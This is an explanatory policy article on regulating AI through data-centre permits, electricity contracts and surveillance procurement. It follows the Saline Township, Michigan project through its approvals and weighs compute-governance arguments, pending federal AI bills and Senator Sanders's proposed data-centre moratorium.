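# Governing AI through Data Centres, Electricity and Surveillance Systems, and Whether Such Infrastructure Can Be Undone

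## What gets built for AI, and who must approve it

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence through rules on models or rules on facilities. A model rule applies to an AI model or its developer, such as a requirement to test the model before release. A facility rule applies to a building, its power supply or its equipment, whatever model runs there. Interest in facility rules has grown quickly since 2025 because advanced AI needs very large buildings, and officials already have power over construction and electricity. Proposals range from conditions on a single project to a bill in the US Congress that would halt large AI data centres until Congress passes AI legislation. In July 2026, New York's governor paused some state permits for such centres. People make a similar case for restricting cameras and tracking databases early. Both arguments depend largely on whether infrastructure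 is hard to remove once it exists.

### Training, running and the chips they need

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets those numbers. A computer predicts the next fragment of a text, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce its error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished numbers to answer a request. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplications that can happen at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and other specialised AI chips do thousands of these at once, far more than an ordinary processor. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power that training and inference use.

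One chip would take centuries to train a leading model, so developers divide the work among tens of thousands. After each step the chips have to combine their adjustments before the next step can start, and a slow connection delays all of them. The chips therefore sit close together, joined by short, very fast links. Running a large model takes a smaller cluster, because the model does not fit in one chip's memory and has to be split across a group of neighbouring chips. Separate groups need to exchange little data, so a company can answer its users from many sites. Training can also be split between sites to some extent. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, using its own high-speed network between them.

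An AI data centre is a facility that houses such chips. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) compares the power demand of these sites with that of ordinary data centres. Most data centres built in the past draw 1 to 2 megawatts or less. New requests for grid connections generally exceed 100 megawatts, and some approach 1,000 megawatts (one gigawatt) for a single facility.

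### From megawatts to chips

The size of a data centre is now usually given in megawatts, which measure the rate at which it uses electricity. This has become the standard because developers seldom publish chip counts, they replace chips every few years, and floor area is a poor guide to the equipment inside. The power supply outlasts several generations of equipment and limits how much of it can run. The figure normally refers to the load of the whole facility, including cooling. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that a 100-megawatt site uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households.

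A rough conversion shows what that buys. Suppose cooling and power losses add 25% to what the computers themselves draw. A 100-megawatt site then has 80 megawatts left for computers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that data centres have installed in large numbers since 2025, holds 72 AI chips and draws about 120 kilowatts. The arithmetic is:

- 100 MW ÷ 1.25 = 80 MW, or 80,000 kW
- 80,000 kW ÷ 120 kW per rack ≈ 667 racks
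- 667 racks × 72 chips ≈ 48,000 chips

Storage and networking outside the racks would lower the number somewhat. If those chips trained one model for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than fifteen times as many as the research group Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

The ratio changes with each generation of hardware. If a newer rack draws 200 kilowatts for the same 72 chips, the site holds about 29,000 chips, and each does far more work. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and is due to rise another fourfold by 2027. A fixed legal threshold in megawatts therefore corresponds to more compute each year as chips become more efficient.

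### How much is under way

The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of world demand and equivalent to 55 gigawatts running continuously. Their consumption grew by 17% that year, and consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. The agency projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) reports a lower estimate of 447 terawatt-hours for 2025 and a forecast of 565 for 2026. No complete public register of data centres exists to settle the difference.

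The investment is easier to follow, because the largest builders report to shareholders. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the October guidance of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026. In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). These totals include some non-AI spending, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out builders such as Oracle. Microsoft has lowered its figure by $5 billion since July because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Construction looks like a point of control partly because finished facilities were scarce even though money was available.

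### One project through its approvals

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. Related Digital, a property developer, chose it for a 1,383-megawatt data centre that will serve Oracle, a software and cloud company, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By the conversion above, a site that size could hold about 660,000 chips. At full load all year, it would use about 12 terawatt-hours, or 2.5% of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. Actual consumption will probably be lower, at least at first, because operators fill their buildings gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they initially need.

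**Local zoning.** American towns and counties decide how land in each area may be used. The Saline site was farmland, so Related Digital needed the township to rezone it. On 10 September 2025 the township board voted four to one against rezoning (Planet Detroit, 2025). The project conflicted with the township's master plan, and the township's treasurer said the emergency services were not ready for it. Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later.

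Their claim was "exclusionary zoning". Laws against this practice were first meant to stop towns from using zoning to keep out poorer or minority residents. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* explains that in Michigan the claim can also succeed where a township has a zoning category but has assigned no land to it. Saline Township had an industrial category and no industrial land. The board settled after its lawyers warned of damages. A resident recalled that the lawyers had cited a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community.

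The resulting consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order, dates from 15 October. Related Digital agreed to pay $4 million for farmland preservation, $2 million for community projects and $8 million for fire services. It also accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels, a ban on using water for cooling, a fund for eventual decommissioning and a commitment not to expand. Fred Lucas, the township's attorney, called the deal "the lesser of two evils". The payments total $14 million, or 0.2% of the $7 billion project cost reported that December in *MPSC Approves DTE's Application To Service Saline Data Center* (Mathews, 2025). Later coverage put the cost at $43 billion, a figure that may include the chips. A resident, Kathryn Haushalter, tried to join the case and contest the agreement. By February 2026 she could hear the construction traffic from indoors, and that month a judge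 refused her request, according to TV20 Detroit's *Judge rules against Saline Township resident's motion to intervene*.

**State air and water permits.** Michigan's environment department decides whether a project may alter wetlands, streams and floodplains. It held a hearing on the Saline application on 18 December 2025. *Saline River at center of permit request* (Braddock, 2026) reports that the project needed a further permit concerning the river in July 2026, when the site was already under construction. Air permits matter because data centres' backup diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles. The federal Clean Air Act sets the framework for these permits, and states issue most of them. They matter more where a developer burns gas on site as its main power supply, which more American developers now plan to do because grid connections are slow.

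**The grid connection.** A large load is a customer big enough to need its own grid study and terms, often at 50 to 100 megawatts or more. Before a utility connects one, its engineers work out whether the lines, substations and power plants can carry it and what the utility must add. DTE Electric, the utility serving Saline, negotiated two special contracts with Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary, one of them for battery storage. T&D World's *Michigan Public Service Commission Approves Six Energy Storage Projects Totaling 1,332 MW* reports that the batteries will have more capacity than a 1,150-megawatt gas plant that DTE recently built, and that Green Chile will pay for them over 15 years.

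**The state utility commission.** A utility with a local monopoly cannot set prices on its own, so a state commission reviews its rates and special contracts. DTE applied to the Michigan Public Service Commission on 3 November 2025, four days after the companies announced the project. It asked for approval *ex parte*, meaning without a contested case in which opponents could call witnesses and test the evidence. The commission took public comments, then approved the contracts on 18 December. Its main condition was that DTE must absorb any cost of serving the site that it cannot recover from Green Chile (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2025). According to Bridge Michigan, the commissioners also accepted DTE's calculation that the deal would save other customers $300 million a year.

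The state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, thought this was far too quick. In her office's *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE's Application* (2025), she pointed to more than 5,500 public comments and to officials of both parties who had asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to slow down. The commission later refused to rehear the case. Part of the frustration came from its limited role. The commission said its only jurisdiction in the case was over the rates a data centre customer pays. It could not reject the contracts to save farmland, and it had no more authority than the township over what OpenAI might train there.

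No US federal agency licenses data centres as such. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, and in December 2025 it ordered new rules for data centres that connect directly at power plants in the country's largest grid region. Federal environmental review applies when a project needs federal land, money or a federal permit. A state may handle the permitting instead, as Michigan does under the federal wetlands programme for most of its inland waters. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, but an American company needs no licence to install them in the United States.

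The approvals at Saline overlapped. The zoning dispute was over before the public knew that OpenAI was involved. The commission approved the power contracts 99 days after the township's refusal, on the same day as the wetlands hearing. Opposition has kept growing since. In November 2026 an Oracle executive conceded that the industry had mishandled the rollout at Saline, and advocacy groups expected Governor-elect Jocelyn Benson's administration to impose a statewide moratorium, according to Blitchok (2026), in *Data center news*.

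### The European Union and China

In the European Union, too, local planners and grid operators make most of the decisions, under national law. EU law also requires environmental assessments for projects with significant effects, and it requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year. That threshold covers many ordinary sites. The United States has no comparable nationwide reporting requirement.

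China's central government steers large data centres towards eight designated hubs, many in western provinces with cheaper land and power, under a national programme launched in 2022 called "East Data, West Computing". Planning authorities review a project's energy use before construction, and state-owned companies run the grid. Local governments compete for projects and do not always follow the plan, but Beijing can redirect construction across the country in a way that no American authority can.

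### Surveillance infrastructure

The infrastructure for tracking people is cheaper and more scattered. A licence-plate camera network, one common example, has five parts. A camera on a pole photographs each passing car. A database stores the plate number with the time and place. Search software lets an officer look up a plate, or every car of a certain colour that passed on a certain night. A sharing agreement opens those records to police elsewhere, and a vendor contract sets the price, the storage period and who controls the data. A city can end one part and leave the others working. If it takes down its cameras, for instance, records it has already shared may remain in another agency's files.

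Police in the United States usually buy such a system through ordinary local procurement. The department makes a request, and the city council approves the contract or the budget that pays for it. Below a spending limit that varies by city, a police chief or city manager can often sign alone, and grants or free trials can postpone a council vote until after the cameras are installed. Some cities require a public report and a vote before police acquire any surveillance technology. Shops and homeowners' associations can buy cameras themselves and give police access. Because the equipment is small and needs little power, a purchase seldom involves rezoning or a utility commission, so residents may have no hearing to attend.

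All this is often called "monitoring", but compute monitoring is different. It means registering, reporting on or inspecting computing facilities to learn how much compute exists and what it is used for. An inspector might count the chips in a building or check its electricity use against its declared purpose, whereas a police officer who searches a database for a car is carrying out surveillance. The two can overlap, because a government that wants to know what a data centre is doing may ask its operator to identify the customers who rent the chips. Most of those customers are companies, but if the records name individuals, the compute rule needs its own privacy limits.

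## Why regulate the facility instead of the model

None of the approvals at Saline covered what OpenAI might train there. People who want to govern AI through such approvals anyway have four main reasons. Computing hardware is easier to find and count than software. Cities and states already regulate land and electricity. Construction takes long enough to give warning. And people who live near a proposed data centre will vote against it, whatever they think about AI. There is a serious objection to each reason, and the first has weakened somewhat since researchers set it out in 2024.

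### Hardware is easier to find than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is a good point of control because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies make it.

AI data centres are detectable because they are large. The paper's example was a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, then the leading AI chip. A system of eight drew 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needed more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Sites have since grown so large that outsiders can measure them using satellite images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how researchers identify chillers and cooling towers in the images, use them to estimate the site's power capacity, and check the result against permits. Their first release covered 13 American sites with about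 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide in recent years. By September 2026 the database held 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It still doesn't cover more than half of the world's AI compute, and a government that wanted to hide a site could build it underground or inside another industrial building.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Software is much harder to withhold once it is public. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. The same problem applies to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

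An inspector can measure computing power by counting chips and multiplying by their rated speed, but nobody can measure a research team's talent this way.

The chip supply chain was extremely concentrated in 2024. One Dutch company, ASML, made the machines that print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. Manufacturing is still concentrated, but design is less so. Google holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that runs on chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Ownership of compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

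Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other things that go into a model, and against the trained model itself:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

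Only a few dozen organisations can build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), so a model rule would also have few companies to supervise, which weakens the case for regulating the facility instead. The supply chain argument is about chips, so it is of little use to a county that controls only land. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the American group Public Knowledge, argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that a data centre needs land, electricity, cooling, fibre and chips, and that only the most advanced chips are hard to get elsewhere.

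Compute also becomes a worse measure of danger over time, as the 2024 paper warned, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less of it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes a 100-megawatt site 90 days. At the low end of the range, a site with the same type of chip could do it in the same time three years later on 3.7 megawatts (100 ÷ 3³). At the high end, 1.7 megawatts would be enough after one year. The range is too wide to predict how long a given threshold will last, but even at the low end, three years would be enough to move the training from a very conspicuous site to one that few people would notice.

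*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other gaps. A developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each answer. It can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can also adapt an existing model to a new purpose, typically using less than 1% of the original training compute. The first method is a partial exception, because heavy use of it may itself need a large cluster.

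Smuggling makes chip counts less reliable. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang testified that he had been unaware of it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The argument for regulating the facility holds up best for the largest training runs. By Barnett's account, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a rule about large buildings is much more likely to reach the training than the use. Sastry and colleagues accordingly wanted governments to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and most of their examples were registers, reports and technical controls on chips. Their list of possible uses also included changing the overall pace of AI, but they disagreed among themselves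 about which items were desirable.

### Powers that cities and states already have

A town board can vote on a rezoning request next month, while Congress has yet to pass a binding law on the development of frontier models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. For people who think the matter is urgent, the weak power that local boards already have may be more useful than a stronger federal power that has not been enacted.

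The strong ones now exist at least on paper. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Their main differences are these:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
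| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

Suppose a company trains a model at Saline that could help an amateur make a pathogen. Under the SAFE draft, evaluators would test the model before the company's own staff could use it, and the Commerce Secretary could forbid its release from any building in the country. No Michigan official involved in the Saline approvals could have ordered such a test. But none of these tests would help a resident who breathes the exhaust from backup generators.

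The SAFE draft also blurs the line between regulating the facility and regulating the model. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to its frontier models, including compute. A federal agency could cap the computing power behind a model without using building permits, and the cap would apply at any site the developer used. This seems a more direct way to get what many supporters of facility rules want. However, SAFE is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

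States are less limited to regulating land and power than the argument suggests. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already apply to frontier developers and address catastrophic risks and safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The argument from existing powers is therefore strongest for cities and counties. For states, the choice depends partly on which laws would survive federal preemption. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, but earlier in the year the Trump administration proposed a framework that would bar states from making their own AI rules. A state that lost its AI laws this way would probably keep its zoning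 and utility laws, because they serve many other purposes.

### Construction gives warning

A government can see a gigawatt data centre being planned and built, whereas a company can release a new model with no public notice. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the wait for each way of getting more compute: almost none for renting chips, about half a year for buying up to $1 billion worth, one to two years for building a $3 billion data centre, and two to three years for building a very large one with its own power plant. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt. Companies usually apply for permits before construction starts, so a government that watches the applications can learn roughly how much compute a company will have.

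The warning time is shorter than those figures imply, because large sites open in stages. Microsoft's Fairwater project was forecast to take 18 months from its first phase to full operation. Power figures also understate the growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that since 2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Those rates equal yearly growth of about 2.3 times for power and 3.3 times for computing capacity, so each megawatt at the record-holding site delivers about 40% more compute than a year earlier.

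A more basic objection is that construction shows how much computing capacity a site will have, but little about how it will be used. Once a site is running, its operator can start a training run without asking a planning board, and a developer without a building can rent one. The public may not learn who the tenant is until after the zoning fight, as happened at Saline. Early notice also does little for an official who has no power to act on it. On this point, the facility permit has an advantage over the pending federal bills. If the SAFE draft became law on the day a company broke ground, a company building as fast as the quickest in Epoch AI's records could finish before most of the law took effect. Only the draft's emergency powers to halt a model would be available almost at once.

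### Votes that AI safety alone does not supply

Residents who object to a data centre's noise at a zoning meeting can help stop it from being built, even though they may have no opinion on whether AI could escape human control. Local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), which describes land-use fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI. AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* reports that opponents had defeated at least 13 data centres in Indiana alone by December 2025.

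Polls offer similar evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* reports a Pew Research Center finding that Americans view data centres' effects on the environment, energy costs and nearby residents' quality of life negatively, though they are more positive about the economic effects. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. The polls covered separate questions, and neither shows that people who dislike a data centre would keep opposing it after the developer had fixed the noise, or that people who want AI to slow down would accept a construction ban as the way to do it.

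Some organisers target data centres mainly to gain bargaining power. Astra Taylor, a writer and organiser, calls data centres an "industry chokepoint" in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) presents a moratorium as leverage for democratic control of AI and states that it is not the final goal. MediaJustice takes a harder line in *Cracking the AI Empire*, backing communities that want to stop a project outright, with no fallback deal in mind, because it thinks a flat refusal opens more room for new policy.

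The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has written the most detailed programme of this kind. Its *AI Regulation* treats rules for buildings and rules for models as going "hand in hand", so that any data centre that is built cannot serve technology that harms people. The institute wants local limits on government use of AI, state bans on uses such as predictive policing and emotion detection, and independent oversight from data collection through to deployment. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* adds a national pause of limited length, during which states and utility commissions would write their rules. The pause would be national to address a collective-action problem. A new data centre can raise bills across a whole utility region, so a town that refuses one may still pay more if it is built just over the border.

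Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont supports a federal moratorium for different reasons. A February 2026 statement from his office began with land, water and electricity costs, then turned to the loss of tens of millions of jobs, and ended with the fear that AI could become smarter than humans and escape their control. Sanders later told The Washington Post, in an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that the aim was to slow the technology and give Congress time to debate safeguards.

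The two cases support a pause from nearly opposite views of AI. The AI Now Institute calls the technology largely unproven and doubts its promised productivity gains. Sanders expects it to change more lives than the Industrial Revolution did, and to do so faster. The two camps would have more trouble agreeing on when to end a pause than on whether to start one, since a strict testing regime for superhuman AI might satisfy Sanders's camp but do little to address the institute's objections.

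### Whether a moratorium helps or harms the cause

Purser shares many of Sanders's worries but rejects the moratorium as a remedy. In Asterisk, Purser compares it to a shot that has to bounce twice, because it regulates buildings to limit compute and limits compute to pause capabilities. Each step weakens the effect, partly because companies can build elsewhere. The bill also ties together safety, jobs, electricity prices and union labour, which in Purser's view makes progress on any one of them less likely. Purser argues that Congress should govern the technology itself. It could fund an AI safety institute with the authority to demand evaluations, tighten chip export controls, protect whistleblowers and improve unemployment insurance. Purser also asks what Sanders would do with the extra time a pause provided. The AI Now Institute answers this at length, but much of its answer concerns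 AI's present uses rather than the loss of human control.

Purser worries that a progressive moratorium could lead the public to see AI safety as a left-wing cause. Some people in the AI safety movement share this worry. They want a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, enforced by international monitoring of data centres, and they expect the moratorium to make that harder to win. They argue that much of the public opposition to data centres rests on weak claims about water and energy, and that critics who can refute those claims will also dismiss the warnings about catastrophe. This would give later proposals to regulate compute a bad reputation from the start.

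Some of the environmental claims are weaker than others. Related Digital agreed not to use any water for cooling at Saline, so a general complaint about water would be wrong there. The complaint about bills is harder to dismiss, because Michigan's utility commission made it the subject of its main condition at Saline.

The predicted partisan split has not clearly appeared so far. The Philadelphia Inquirer story quoted Morgan Scarboro of MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, as seeing "no clear partisan divide" on data centres. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was backing limits on them. In July, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced a bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Two months later Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat,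 were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). There is some evidence of a split, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act and only one Republican backs the SAFE draft. Nobody knows how many Republicans would have signed if Sanders had never proposed a moratorium. But the strong form of the prediction, that Republicans would leave the subject alone, looks wrong.

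The best reply to Purser's essay came from a reader, who argued that the bill may be useful precisely because it mixes causes. People worried about their electricity bills hear about the wider risks of AI from someone who has taken that worry seriously, and may listen. The reader compared this to the American movement for more housing, in which libertarians, developers, young renters and some socialists work together despite disliking one another. The comparison is only partly right, because those groups all want more homes, whereas a neighbour who wants a quieter data centre and a campaigner who wants no superintelligence can stop being allies as soon as the developer installs quieter fans.

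Another argument is that the moratorium can be useful as a threat even if it doesn't pass, because it gives the industry a reason to accept regulation of models. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs a group in favour of AI safeguards, warned that "plan B is Bernie at the moment" if the White House failed to get its light regulation through.

Some critics on the left object for another reason. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls the moratorium a strategic blunder that would probably concentrate wealth further. The ownership figures make that plausible, because if five companies hold 71% of the compute and nobody may build more, compute becomes scarcer and smaller rivals cannot catch up.

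### One building, two businesses

Much of the argument depends on officials being able to recognise an AI data centre. Suppose a 100-megawatt building has four halls that draw equal power. A bank rents three for payments and fraud checks, and an AI company rents the fourth. That is close to the average mix, since AI made up about a quarter of data-centre workloads in 2025, according to a figure in Asterisk. Pausing the building would hold up 75 megawatts of ordinary computing to stop 25 megawatts of AI.

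Lawmakers can try to write a definition that separates AI data centres from others. Sanders's bill covers any site that develops AI models at scale, and also any site above 20 megawatts that supplies 20 kilowatts or more to each rack. Purser objects that ordinary cloud and business sites also meet the second test. That test can also miss AI sites. A rack holding two eight-chip H100 systems draws 20.4 kilowatts, just over the threshold, while a rack holding one draws 10.2. An operator that only ran finished models could put one system in each rack and fall outside the definition, though it would need more floor space. A limit of 100 kilowatts per rack would exempt most banks and still cover Nvidia's newer 120-kilowatt racks, but it would also exempt nearly all the older AI chips.

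Counting AI chips would be more accurate than measuring racks, but somebody would have to go inside or trust the operator's report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite images as a highly feasible way to spot data centres under construction, but says they are unlikely to show which ones are for AI. A rule that treats the bank and the AI company differently therefore needs some compute monitoring, which a building permit does not provide.

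A harder case is a single cluster that runs two models, one that translates documents and one that can design pathogens. Both use the same chips and power, so a limit on megawatts cannot distinguish between them. To stop only the second, a regulator has to know what the chips are doing. Barnett describes two ways to do this, detecting forbidden kinds of work or verifying that the chips run only approved models. Either is in effect a rule about models, enforced at the data centre. Closing the whole data centre would stop the translation too, and if anyone had copied the second model, a few chips elsewhere could still run it.

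A rule on the model handles this case more neatly if the developer obeys it, but works badly against someone who steals the model. Sastry and colleagues gave this as a reason to intervene during training, when the work still needs many chips and there is no model yet to steal. This is the best argument for regulating the facility at all, though it supports requiring operators to report very large training runs much better than it supports limiting how many data centres a state may have.

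### When the developer brings its own power

Most facility rules now in force are justified by local harms, which developers can often remove. A rule that protects electricity customers, for example, loses most of its purpose when a company builds and pays for its own generation. A site that keeps a grid connection for emergencies still imposes some costs on others, but these are much smaller, and the company can pay them too. Early in 2026, technology executives committed in Washington to paying for the electricity they use. Once the Michigan commission was satisfied about costs, it had no other ground for refusing the Saline contracts.

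When a data centre generates its own power, complaints often shift from electricity bills to air pollution. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran 35 gas turbines at its Memphis site without pollution controls or adequate permits. Clean-air law is a separate ground for action, and a separate agency enforces it. A developer can satisfy that agency too, by using cleaner turbines or batteries and solar panels, and can then address noise and water use. These changes help the neighbours but leave the company free to train any model it likes.

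That is a success if the aim was to protect the neighbours, as supporters of electricity rules can fairly point out to critics, but a failure if the aim was to slow AI or make it safer. A legislature that wants to slow AI or make it safer has to write that aim into the law. Sanders's bill does this by making the end of the pause depend on AI legislation as well as electricity costs, so a company could not end it by building a power plant. The mixture that Purser calls a grab bag would also keep the moratorium from lapsing. A utility commission cannot copy it, because the law limits the grounds for the commission's decisions. If commissioners cited electricity rates to reject a data centre when their real concern was superintelligence, the developer could show a court that its power cost other customers nothing, and would have a good chance of winning.

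## Moratoria: stopping construction until a condition is met

Sanders's bill would stop construction until Congress passed certain AI laws. Other moratoria have an end date. In September 2026 Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, told state agencies to stop granting state land to data centre projects until 1 July 2027, as Porter (2026) reported in *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*. A third kind lasts until a task is finished, such as New York's current pause, which ends when a state department completes an environmental study.

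How a pause ends determines which side has to win the next vote. Oregon can grant land again next July unless officials act, so opponents of data centres have to fight for an extension. Under Sanders's bill, the pause would continue until Congress ended it, so companies that wanted to build would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. That is much of the bill's appeal for people who see a moratorium as leverage. But Congress often fails to agree, so the ban could last for years without anyone having decided that it should.

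### What S. 4214 would stop

Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), numbered S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. A site is covered if it meets either of the two tests mentioned earlier: AI work "at scale", or a load above 20 megawatts with equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Liquid cooling can take the place of the dense rack in the second test. Here is how three imaginary sites would fare:

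| Site | AI at scale? | Above 20 MW? | Dense racks or liquid cooling? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW, trains AI models | Yes | No | Irrelevant | Covered by the first test |
| 30 MW, bank computing in 25 kW racks | No | Yes | Yes | Covered by the second test |
| 200 MW, air-cooled data storage in 10 kW racks | No | Yes | No | Not covered |

The storage site draws 13 times as much power as the training site and would strain the grid far more. Exempting it fits the bill's purpose of slowing AI but not its purpose of protecting electricity customers. The bank, by contrast, does no AI work at scale but still has to stop building. Under a literal reading, a building meets the second test if it contains just one 20-kilowatt rack.

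The first test covers running models as well as training them. An operator who spread the chips thinly across racks would therefore avoid the second test but still meet the first if the work was "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The 15-megawatt site could hold roughly 7,000 modern AI chips, which most people would call large, but a regulator or a court would have to decide whether a university with a few hundred chips was operating at scale.

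Splitting up a project would do little to help a developer avoid the moratorium, because connected sites under common ownership count as one. Three neighbouring 19-megawatt buildings owned by sister companies would form a single 57-megawatt site. Under the same clause, the storage company's whole site might count as an AI data centre if the company used one hall to run a chatbot for millions of people.

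Once the bill became law, construction or upgrading could not "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" would stop work already under way, so the builders at Saline would have to leave the site as it stood. Finished data centres could keep running, but their owners could not upgrade them. The bill also leaves "upgrading" undefined. Since its definition of a data centre includes the server racks, replacing old racks with better ones might well count.

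The effect of a moratorium depends heavily on whether it covers replacement chips. If compute per megawatt keeps growing by about 40% a year, an operator who replaced all of a site's chips after two years would nearly double the site's compute (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96) without a new building or power line. A pause that covered replacement chips would limit compute at existing sites as well as new ones. Otherwise, the largest owners could keep growing for years in their existing buildings, while newcomers could not.

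The bill sets no fines. The Energy Department could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, and it would publish quarterly reports on each site.

### The laws that would have to come first

Congress would have to do three things before construction could resume. First, it would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release, to ensure they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Second, it would have to ensure that workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share AI companies' wealth with the public. Third, it would have to set terms for any data centre built or upgraded afterwards. These data centres could not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the affected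 communities could approve or reject them. Saline Township's vote against rezoning would presumably have held under the community approval requirement.

The MONITOR Act would meet part of the first requirement because it requires approval before release. None of the three federal AI bills described earlier comes close to meeting the second. Some of the terms are also hard to satisfy. A data centre that used any gas power would worsen climate change slightly, so a strict reading would block most projects even after Congress acted.

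A law that did everything on the list would restart construction only if it also included a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium". This requirement leaves the decision to Congress. Without it, a developer could argue in court that some new AI law was close enough to the list and that building should resume.

However, the bill does not bind Congress to the list. One Congress cannot prevent a later one from changing an ordinary law, so a future majority could end the pause with a one-sentence law and pass no AI safeguards. The list is best understood as an opening demand, and the bill's legal force comes from halting construction by default.

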